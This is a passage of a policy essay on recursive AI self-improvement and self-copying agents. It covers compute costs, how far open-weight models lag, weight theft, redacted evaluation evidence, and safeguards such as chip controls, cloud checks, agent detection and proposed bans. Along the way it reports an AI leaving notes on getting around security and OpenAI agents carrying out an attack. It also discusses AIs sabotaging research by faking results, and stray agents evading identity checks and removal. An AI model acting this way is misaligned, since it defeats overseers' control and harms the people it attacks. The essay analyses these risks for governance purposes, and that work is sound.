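The limited evidence so far doesn't favour Salib's argument. Claude already does much of the work of building the models that will replace it, but this doesn't test the argument directly, because people ask Claude to do that work and current models may not have the lasting goals the argument requires. Schlak relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that an AI inside OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could get around the company's security measures. If the report is accurate, that AI was helping its successors when, by Salib's argument, it should fear them. But a few notes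 aren't enough to tell what the AI was trying to achieve.

Salib also suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building better ones, by corrupting data, planting bugs and faking results. He presents this as a possible way for AI to save humanity from itself. It would also be a loss of control, because the developers could not trust their own experiments. One reader doubted that this situation could last.

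Even if Salib is right about what a capable AI would choose, the AI may not get to decide. Someone who wants a self-improving system can retrain a model that refuses to build one, or download a different model.

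## Who could do it: compute, models and know-how

Anyone who wants to start a self-improving system needs chips, a capable model, and the skill to use them. The amounts needed vary greatly with what the system is meant to improve.

| Feat | What it takes | Who can manage it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Improving a scaffold** | A capable model, downloaded or rented, and anything from pocket money to tens of thousands of dollars to run it | Almost anyone who can program |
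| **Improving a small model** | One powerful chip, free training software, and a capable model to act as the researcher | Students, hobbyists and small firms |
| **Producing a successor to a frontier model** | Computing worth billions of dollars, and experienced staff | A few companies, and perhaps some states |

People often use evidence about one row of this table in arguments about another. The hobbyist's overnight run and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which costs about $22,000 a run, both belong in the top row. Both leave the underlying model unchanged, so a more ambitious actor will want to change the model too.

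### One chip and 700 experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a free program of about 630 lines that lets an AI agent do research on a single graphics chip. A person writes the agent's instructions in one file. The agent edits another file, which contains the design and training code for a small language model. It can change the shape of the network, the training method, or how many examples the model trains on at a time. The program then trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it wasn't trained on. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

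The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the small model would need to encode each byte of new text. A model that predicts well needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Because of the five-minute time limit, a larger network can score worse than a smaller one that gets through more examples.

The agent ran roughly 700 experiments in about two days and found about 20 changes that worked together and carried over to larger models (jacobbrooke95, 2026, *The Loop Is Closing*). These changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Seven hundred five-minute runs take 58 hours on one chip, which comes to about $175 at a rental price of $3 an hour, plus the cost of the agent. Only one experiment in 35 helped, but the experiments could run unattended.

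So a person with a modest budget can automate a real piece of AI research with no company watching. But AutoResearch isn't recursive, because the large general-purpose model that edits the code is improving a separate, tiny model. After two days, the tiny model trains faster, but the large one is no better at research. For the process to be recursive, the trained model would have to take over editing the code, and a model at the level of GPT-2 can't program.

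It is also unclear how much the agent adds. Programmers have long had software that tunes a model's training settings by statistical search, without a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared such software with agents using Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Among the methods that relied on a language model alone, only the agent that could freely edit the training code kept up with the older software, and it didn't beat the best of those programs.

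Larger agents did better when they could edit code freely. The version of Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9910, and the version with 27 billion scored 0.9814 (lower is better). Size made no difference when the agents could only pick settings from a fixed range. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, failed to produce working code in 87% to 94% of its free-editing attempts.

Older, cheaper software might therefore have found much of Karpathy's 11% improvement. But the study tested fairly weak agents. If free editing improves with the model, each stronger open-weight release improves AutoResearch without anyone changing its code. The hobbyist could run the 27-billion-parameter agent at home, since a compressed version fits in the memory of a good graphics card, but she would probably have to rent a second chip for the training.

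Sceptics also point out, jacobbrooke95 reports, that AutoResearch improved an existing design and didn't invent a new one. Such small gains can still be worth a lot to somebody with enough hardware. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found savings that free up 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. That percentage would free up 7,000 chips for a company with a million, while an 11% saving frees up about a ninth of one chip for the hobbyist.

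### The compute objection

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, makes the case that people outside the leading companies can't start recursive self-improvement any time soon. Current open-weight models aren't intelligent enough for it and can't work alone for long enough. Smaller developers couldn't use them for it anyway, because research and training take too much compute. And the best models for AI research sit inside the leading companies, with a lead that is probably growing.

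The post's author works for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the post also calls recursive self-improvement the biggest current problem people face from AI and urges governments to stop frontier development. It claims only that the danger won't start with open-weight models.

Compute is the hardest part of the question to answer. An idea for training a model has to be tested at a large enough scale for the result to carry over to the full training run. If 1% of full scale is enough, each test takes a little over a minute for a model that trains in two hours, but costs $10 million for a model that costs $1 billion to train. An AI that produces a hundred good ideas an hour is little use to someone who can't afford to test any of them. This is the fixed-compute case of the feedback model, in which progress can slow down even though AI does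 all the research.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, said on social media that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. This figure is not a measurement. If it is roughly right, a company that could run all of Karpathy's 58 hours of experiments in parallel could finish them in about 21 seconds.

Money isn't enough either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars, well above the hundreds of millions in the *International AI Safety Report*. The estimates may differ partly because of whether they include failed experiments. According to Second Thoughts, only five companies had spent billions by the spring of 2026, and three of them weren't succeeding. Meta, for example, had suffered from dysfunction and high leadership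 turnover. Motivation and a downloaded model certainly won't provide know-how that even billions of dollars don't reliably buy.

The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. In early November, an outsider couldn't download them, rent them, or train on their answers.

These arguments are convincing for successors to frontier models, but they have little bearing on the other two rows of the table. They also leave out how much an outsider inherits. Somebody else has already paid to train an open-weight model, so most of the ability an outsider ends up with will come free with the download. Fine-tuning the model (training it a little further for a new purpose) takes little expertise or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

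Some outsiders are rich. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has $650 million, enough to pay for several $100 million training runs, and a rich state could pay for many more. A lack of compute limits careful and careless actors alike, so it gives no protection from a rich, careless one.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones. In July, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about 6 months and says it has stayed there for several years.

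Moonshot admits that its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, is behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But CBS News reports that the company also claims its model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of task, rebuilding software projects from scratch.

The length of task that the best models can finish has been doubling about every 4 months, so a model that is 4 months behind should manage tasks half as long. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about 40 hours. If the same lags apply to task length, the best open-weight models can manage about 20 hours, or 12 hours if they are 7 months behind. These figures are for tidy tasks that a program can check, and open-weight models may do worse on messier work than their benchmark scores suggest. Even so, the claim that they are "not long-running enough" was at best true in November 2026. A few months after a closed model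 can work for long enough, an open-weight model probably can too.

Measuring the lag in months can understate the gap in ability. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, 4 months now bring as much progress as 8 months used to, and the same lag means twice the gap. So danielms can be right that the gap is widening even if Epoch's figure stays the same. Comparisons with public models also leave out unreleased ones. One of the three Anthropic models finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, which adds 3 or 4 months to the true lag.

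Downloading a model is easier than running it. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters and don't fit on a home graphics card, so most people who want to run one at full strength rent servers or pay a hosting company. A hosting company can keep logs and ban customers, much as the provider of a closed model can. Hobbyists are least restricted when they run models on their own cards, but the best models don't fit on those cards.

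### A training run that costs $100 million today

The compute objection gets weaker with time because researchers keep finding better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. This algorithmic progress lets later developers match an earlier model with less computing. Estimates of the computing needed to get the same result a year later range from about a third of the original amount to about a sixtieth.

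If a training run costs C today, an actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the number of years until the actor can afford the run is

t = log(C/B) / log(f)

The table follows a run that costs $100 million today.

| Years from now | Cost falls 3 times a year | Cost falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $100 million | $100 million |
| **1** | $33 million | $10 million |
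| **2** | $11 million | $1 million |
| **3** | $3.7 million | $100,000 |
| **4** | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| **5** | $410,000 | $1,000 |

The cost of the run falls to $1 million, which a small company or a wealthy individual could pay, after 2 years at the faster rate and 4.2 years at the slower one. If the cost fell 60-fold a year, it would reach $1 million in under 14 months. It falls to $10,000, which a hobbyist could pay, after 4 years at the faster rate and 8.4 years at the slower one.

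GPT-2 gives a rough check on these rates. By Karpathy's estimate, it cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and in early 2026 he could train an equally good model for about $73. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips got cheaper. For this one small model, progress was therefore slower than even the low end of the range. The fastest estimates count more things as progress, such as better training data and learning from the answers of stronger models. Someone who only wants to catch up benefits from all of these, so the high figures aren't necessarily exaggerated for this purpose. But some methods save a lot only in very large training runs, and would do less for a person with $1 million.

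The table also leaves out staff, failed experiments and data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how companies now build huge numbers of practice environments, in which a model tries actions and earns rewards. A latecomer with the chips would still have to build or buy these environments. But latecomers can skip most of the pioneers' experiments, because they know which ideas worked.

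### Whether the moving frontier protects anyone

By the time a training run that costs $100 million today costs $1 million, the leading developers will have better models. In an example from Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. After 4.2 years at that rate, each would have grown a hundredfold. A small actor with $1 million could then train a model as good as one that costs $100 million today, while the leaders would have models that would cost $1 trillion to train today. Compute may well not keep tripling for that long, but even with much slower growth, the gap would be vast.

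A head start like that helps against some dangers. If a criminal attacks a bank with a four-year-old model, and the bank has spent those four years fixing every weakness that newer models could find, the attack will probably fail. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if the leading closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people what open-weight models will soon be able to do, and to help people prepare. The post is neutral about open-weight models and grants that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

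A software company can easily send out a patch in six months, but that is a short time for a hospital that runs old machines or a country that needs a new law. A warning is useful only if the leaders notice the danger, say so in public, and find somebody willing to act.

Other dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of what models others have. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would still be dangerous four years later, unless controls on materials or better vaccines had reduced the risk. Self-improvement by a small actor's system falls between these cases. A system running on $1 million of hardware would improve slowly and almost certainly stay behind the leaders, but it wouldn't have to overtake them to escape its owner's control.

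In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, partly out of fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Today anyone can train an equivalent for less than the price of a pair of shoes, and this causes little concern. GPT-2 is safe today more because it was never capable of much harm than because newer models protect against it. The same fall in price would be much more worrying for a model that could run a research laboratory by itself.

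### Stolen weights and borrowed answers

An actor who doesn't want to wait for prices to fall can steal a trained model. Leading companies don't publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would be a one-terabyte file. That would fit on a hard drive that costs less than a phone, and sending it over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours.

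Model weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an internet forum. Frontier developers guard their weights much more closely. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, described a hypothetical worst case to Cybernews for *AI builds its own successors*, in which an AI agent releases a closed model's weights to the public and anybody can then run it. OpenAI was concerned enough about a possible problem with its models to quarantine the weights after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Cybernews.

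An actor who steals a company's model needs only a few rented servers and a scaffold to run autonomous agents as capable as the company's own, probably with fewer safeguards. Theft helps less with self-improvement, because the stolen model can suggest experiments but the thief still needs chips to run them and data to train on.

A stolen model also goes out of date. If open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the public closed ones, and a company keeps its newest model to itself for another 3 or 4 months, then a thief who takes that model on the day it is finished is 7 to 11 months ahead of anyone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. After that, the thief has no advantage unless they have used the time to build something better. Few criminals could do that, but a state with its own data centres might, because it already has the computing power.

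Distillation from a stronger model is a slower shortcut. Transformer reports that it lets smaller companies multiply their compute several times, and that Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of illicitly distilling its models. In the cost example, a fivefold multiplication brings the $1 million run forward by about a year and a half if costs fall threefold each year, and by about eight months if they fall tenfold.

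Distillation can help developers follow the leaders but not overtake them, because the student model mostly acquires capabilities the teacher model already has. It also requires access to the teacher's outputs, so outsiders can't distill models that companies keep to themselves. If the leaders hold back their best models for longer, distillation will help followers less.

### The road map that Anthropic removed

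Methods are even easier to take than weights. A training trick that halves the cost of a model may fit on one page, or an employee who changes jobs may remember it. When costs fall by a factor of three each year, such a trick cuts costs as much as waiting nearly eight months would.

Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public version of its report. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish justified this by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the dangers that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. He said Anthropic thought it had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

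The strength of the safety reason depends on what the missing pages contain. If they explain how to coordinate many thousands of agents in a data centre, rival companies and states would gain, but a hobbyist could do nothing with them. If they describe a cheaper way to train a model, nearly everyone would gain. No outsider can tell which. Both of McCandlish's reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic, which planned to sell shares a few weeks later, was protecting the world, its lead over competitors, or both.

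The harm to outside checking is easier to see. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, as thezvi describes it, METR could tell the public what access it had, that Anthropic had removed material, and whether its findings relied on that material. It couldn't show the evidence, and the redactions also kept it from giving more detailed estimates.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves and not their employers, were sceptical of the study. They complained that it lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seems to follow its spending on compute, which has grown even faster. The second complaint is much like Ball's own. If the critics are right about the spending, the road map is nearly useless to people without compute. The evidence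 that would help to settle this is presumably in the pages Anthropic removed, since they cover what drives the speed-up.

Outside checking has helped before. METR could point out the flaws in Anthropic's February risk report because it had seen the argument. thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. If the material were read confidentially, somebody other than METR could check the evidence without publishing it, though each extra reader would add to the risk of a leak.

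### Why autonomy comes first

Running a model takes far less computing than training one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model learns from. Running it takes about 2 per parameter for every token it processes. If a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, the number of tokens it would have to process to use as much computing as its training did is

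(6 × 15 trillion) / 2 = 45 trillion

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would need about 28,500 years to process some 45 trillion tokens. Agents read much more than they write, but even one that reads 20 tokens for each one it writes would take more than 1,300 years.

Chips work less efficiently when they serve a single agent, so the difference in cost is smaller but still huge. The server in the earlier example of self-copying agents rented for $20 an hour. The $100 million it takes to train one model would rent that server for about 570 years, and $1 million would pay for roughly 70 copies for a month. A small model costs almost nothing to run on a home computer, and some of the systems that copied themselves in the Fudan experiments could run on one.

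| Actor | What it already has | What it lacks for a frontier successor | What it lacks for long-running agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User of an open-weight model** | A model some months behind the leaders | Chips, data, staff and money | Little, apart from servers for the largest models |
| **Thief with stolen weights** | Possibly the world's best model, for less than a year | Chips for experiments and training | Servers, and a way to rent them without getting caught |
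| **Developer with no safety policy** | Staff, some chips and its own models | The leaders' methods, and more chips unless it is very rich | Nothing |
| **State** | Money, and in some cases data centres and spies | Experienced researchers, if it has no strong AI industry | Nothing |

A small actor trying to run a highly autonomous agent today is limited mainly by the ability of the models, and can download more capable ones for free as they are released. To build a better frontier model, the same actor would also need an enormous amount of money.

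Suppose a closed model becomes able to copy itself and keep the copies running in January 2027. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, anyone with a few servers could have an agent that does the same between May and August. Suppose also that in January 2028 a company's AI builds its successor without help, in a training run that costs $1 billion. An open-weight model might be just as good at the research by that summer, but its users wouldn't have $1 billion. The cost of the run would fall to $1 million by January 2031 if it dropped by a factor of 10 each year, or by spring 2034 if it dropped by a factor of 3.

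The dates are invented, but their order would be the same for any plausible numbers. The wait would be shorter for someone who stole a better training method, or whose agents earned enough to pay for the chips. Whether the hobbyist ends up with an agent she can't stop depends on which model she downloads next year. She won't be able to afford an agent that builds a better frontier model than the companies have for as long as anyone can usefully forecast.

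## Which safeguards reach actors who accept no limits

The model that the hobbyist downloads next year will be available because a company chose to publish its weights. That choice is the earliest point at which anyone could limit what she does with it. After that, the model might resist tampering, a cloud company might refuse to serve her, someone might catch an escaped agent, or the computers it attacks might be too well defended. If an actor has to steal the weights, the company's security matters too.

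### The decision to publish weights

A developer can't take back weights it has published. Copies spread quickly, as Transformer notes, and licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose terms ruled out military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. The paper also found no commonly adopted standard for when a model is safe to publish, so one company can release what another would consider too dangerous. It proposes that developers publish the more capable models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and otherwise restrict access.

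The question became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, dozens of companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not join, but that Google and OpenAI did over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatories by early August.

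The companies concede that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They mainly argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

The attack on Hugging Face supports them. CBS News reports that the company's investigators turned to open-weight models after closed ones, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked their work. But the investigators only needed a model that wouldn't refuse, and a closed provider could supply one to defenders whose identity it had checked. Getting access that way might take days that a company under attack doesn't have. It would also have been awkward if the only suitable model had belonged to OpenAI, whose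 agents had carried out the attack.

In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that the company ever wanted to ban open weights. Banning American businesses from using such models, he writes, would protect AI companies from competition but would not reach bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence takes years even when it goes as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines.

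Each side argues from the field that suits its case, either software security or biology. When one person finds a software flaw, everyone can get a patch, but knowing how a pathogen works doesn't produce a vaccine. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest has taken over the debate on all sides. Nvidia, which signed, sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them. These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments, but not to dismiss them.

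Neither side says much about self-improvement. The companies mention "self-improving models" once, as something valuable that open weights let customers own. The signatories include OpenClaw and Ricursive Intelligence, one of the start-ups founded to build self-improving AI.

A rule requiring tests before release would cover every publisher that obeys the law, though it would delay releases somewhat. It would not affect models people have already downloaded, and even one capable developer in a country without the rule could still publish an untested model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China's government would have to agree.

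### Models that resist retraining

A developer could also try to publish a model that people can't easily make dangerous. Fine-tuning proceeds in steps, and at each step the software runs the model on some examples and adjusts its weights slightly. A safeguard that still worked after a very large number of steps meant to remove it would deter most people.

Current safeguards don't reach actors who accept no limits. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) says that careful selection of the training data makes a model about ten times as resistant, but that today's techniques withstand only a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. If a step takes ten seconds on the $20-an-hour server from the earlier example, two hundred steps take 33 minutes and cost $11. A method ten times as resistant would last five and a half hours and cost the attacker about $110.

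The protection also has to hold against the most determined user, because that person can share the altered model. Most people who want a model without refusals download one of the thousands that others have already altered, rather than retraining one themselves.

Even a perfect version of this safeguard would suit some dangers much better than others. A developer can leave the details of dangerous viruses out of the training data and lose only some usefulness to biologists. Self-improvement depends on skill in programming and machine learning, and a model without those skills would lack much of what customers want. The hobbyist also has no refusals to remove, since a request to improve some code doesn't trigger any.

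### Locks on weights and methods

Security inside AI companies is aimed at people trying to steal model weights. A useful safeguard is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte model takes about three months to send, which gives the company plenty of time to notice. Anthropic described limits of this kind in May 2025. According to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI tightened control of its model weights and its agents' internet access after the attack on Hugging Face.

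Such limits slow down researchers who have good reasons to move the files, and they don't stop an employee with a hard drive and physical access to the hardware. They also don't protect research methods. A company can tell fewer people about its methods, but secrecy also keeps information from people who want to check its safety claims, as METR's redacted report showed.

Strong security around model weights delays thieves, including states, but has no effect on a developer that trains its own model or on anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

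### Chips and cloud accounts

Large training runs are hard to hide. If a modern data-centre chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law applies, needs about 32,000 chips for three months. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs around $200 million. Few sellers could supply that much computing, and they would remember who bought it.

Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips, because its own production is limited. He adds that these restrictions would indirectly reduce the danger from models trained where American law doesn't apply. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress on exports to "high-risk actors", went to a Senate committee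 in April.

Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation. The companies behind the July letter defend distillation as a normal technique but accept "targeted" legal measures against unlawful copying. Amodei says he agrees with them about that.

Export controls reach foreign states and the developers in them, but not a rich and careless developer at home. They cost chipmakers sales and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. They also become less effective as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

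Cloud companies can check customers wherever they live, but a rogue AI agent would rent far less computing power than a frontier developer. A copy that needs one server looks like any small business, and seventy copies could use seventy separate accounts, so a rule that covers only customers who rent a thousand chips would miss them. Checking the identity of every small customer might work for now, since agents in AISI's 2025 tests struggled with identity checks. But it would inconvenience every student and start-up that rents a server, and an agent could avoid the check by using stolen computers or an account that a sympathetic person opened.

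No cloud company or exporter sees what the hobbyist does with the graphics card she already owns.

### Finding and stopping a stray agent

Police have removed unwanted software from other people's computers before. In August 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners took over Qakbot, a criminal network of more than 700,000 infected computers. They redirected its traffic to servers under FBI control and used those servers to make the infected computers download a program that cut them off from the network. The operation worked because the computers were controlled from a central point that police could take over.

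An agent that carries its own model doesn't depend on a central server, so defenders would have to find its copies one at a time. Large models are easier to find, because a trillion-parameter model won't fit on a home router and most copies would be in data centres, where somebody pays for the electricity they use. But finding the model's files wouldn't show that a copy is rogue, because thousands of legitimate customers run the same ones. A hosting company would have to look for accounts that also guess passwords, open other accounts under false names or pay with stolen cards. Kumari reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests more capable AI could help to detect rogue agents. If so, the argument that defenders need good models applies here too.

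Speed matters because, in the earlier example, copies that could double every month died out only if defenders removed more than half of them each month. The hobbyist who lost the agent could give the quickest warning, but she has no duty to report the loss and has good reason to stay quiet, since she might be liable for the damage.

American pilots who accidentally break a rule usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. A similar promise of leniency to people who lose control of an AI agent might bring in more warnings than a threat of punishment would. It wouldn't help with someone who released the agent on purpose.

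Detection and shutdown can work against an agent no matter who started it, unless it runs in a country whose government protects it. They also subject ordinary customers to surveillance and cause some mistaken shutdowns. The most likely failure is that a few copies of the agent survive on machines nobody checks. If those copies can improve themselves, each failed attempt to remove them leaves behind the ones that were hardest to find, as in *Agentic Mess*.

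### Preparing the targets

As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, well-defended computers keep out both criminals and runaway agents, so preparation works against every class of actor. It is especially useful against self-copying agents, because they need some of the systems they attack, such as hosting accounts and payment systems, to keep running. If these are hard to break into, an agent has more trouble both surviving and doing harm.

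The expense of preparation falls on people who had no part in building the agent, such as hospitals with old machines. Preparation also fails where defence is slow, as Amodei argues about biology. And it doesn't prevent self-improvement, because a model that gets better on its owner's chips hasn't attacked anyone yet. Preparation can only limit what the improved model does afterwards.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

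None of the measures so far would make it illegal to build a self-improving system. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules.

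On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. When they later introduced the bill, their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred instead to AI that exceeds people across most domains. The change was sensible because today's best models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks. In both versions, AI also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

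The pause in the House bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department's head would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already public.

Unlike most AI law, the bill would apply to individuals. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would forbid developing, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and that people acting without a company could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The department could also order a dangerous system taken off the internet or disabled.

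The pause would probably still not cover the hobbyist. If her 27-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion), a quarter of the threshold. If she fine-tuned a much larger model on rented servers, she could be committing a serious crime, but only the hosting company could notice. An order to disable an agent is similarly ineffective until somebody finds the copies.

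Both bills were still in committee in November. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed them. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. But unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

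Critics also object that a ban would give up AI's benefits. Daniel Castro (2026), president of the technology think tank ITIF, called it "a profound mistake" that could deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices. Supporters could reply that a pause only delays those benefits, but the ban on superintelligence has no end date.

### Whether a ban would outlaw ordinary research

Ball's more specific worry is that alarm about self-improvement is producing policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. A careless ban could also stop companies from using AI for safety research.

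One answer is to forbid only AI development that humans do not direct. In the sponsors' press release, Casar describes the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". A rule limited to that would forbid strong recursion but leave weak recursion legal. Ball could accept it, since he supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development.

However, the Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which might include a good coding assistant. The pause would stop covered training no matter how closely people supervised it. Ball's worry about both provisions is reasonable, even if it isn't an argument against a narrower law.

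A narrower law would need a test of who is directing the work, such as how often people change the AI's plans. Without one, the laboratory with the Monday meeting would comply with the law. Inspectors could apply such a test to a few dozen companies with large data centres, but they couldn't inspect every home computer, and an agent left running on one overnight may come closer to what the law forbids than anything a big company does.

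### Slowing the leaders, or everyone

Some people inside the companies want a slower pace without a permanent ban. Willison mentions the July letter on open weights alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July letter about the speed of frontier development that 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed. In a post for OpenAI that Kumari summarises, Pachocki proposes that AI development go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows. He favours coordinated slowdowns when necessary, and thinks the companies' voluntary policies may have to become widely mandated standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

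A slowdown among the leaders would probably slow open-weight developers too, because they learn from the leaders' published work and distil their models. But they might not slow down as much. If the leaders stopped for six months while developers six months behind kept up their old pace, the gap would close, and defenders would lose the early warning it gives them. A slowdown among the leaders therefore works much better if it also covers the developers behind them.

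The most detailed attempt to cover everyone is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and inspectors would check how they used it.

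Sixteen such chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster couldn't break the limit quickly. But better methods would weaken the limit over time. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. This is one reason the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. That ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, and it raises Ball's question again about what counts as ordinary research.

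The MIRI team concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The treaty would also have to hold against states outside the coalition, and a government that signed could cheat. Inspectors can at least look for traces of chips, such as factories, shipments and power lines, but enforcing a ban on ideas has to rely on informants and interviews.

### Where the two problems need different measures

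Even a treaty this strict would do little about stray agents. The $20-an-hour server that runs one copy has about eight chips, which is under the limit of 16. The agent trains nothing, and the model it runs may have been published years before the treaty. Limits on computing can therefore slow self-improvement, but stray agents have to be found before they can be stopped.

| Actor | What could slow its self-improvement | What could limit its autonomous agents |
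|---|---|---|
| **User of an open-weight model** | The price of chips, and checks by cloud companies if the user rents them | Hosting companies, banks and well-defended targets, once an agent leaves the user's machine |
| **Thief with stolen weights** | The same, plus secrecy about research methods | The same, plus a police search for the thief |
| **Developer with no safety policy** | Chip sellers, limits on distillation, and a legal ban where one exists | Inspection of its data centres where the law allows it, and the targets' own defences |
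| **State** | Export controls, and a treaty that inspectors can verify | Other countries' defences, and agreements between governments |

Controls on chips and methods are useful mainly before a system succeeds at improving itself. Once it succeeds and a copy gets out, defenders have to find the copies and protect the targets, as they would with any other stray agent.

The two kinds of measure are also needed at different times, because small actors will probably be able to run self-copying agents years before they can afford to build a successor to a frontier model. A government that spent its whole budget on chip controls might delay self-improvement considerably but have no one ready to respond when the first stray agents appeared. Hosting companies need to have someone to call and the authority to act before an agent gets loose, because an agent that doubles every month will have 64 copies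 after a six-month delay.
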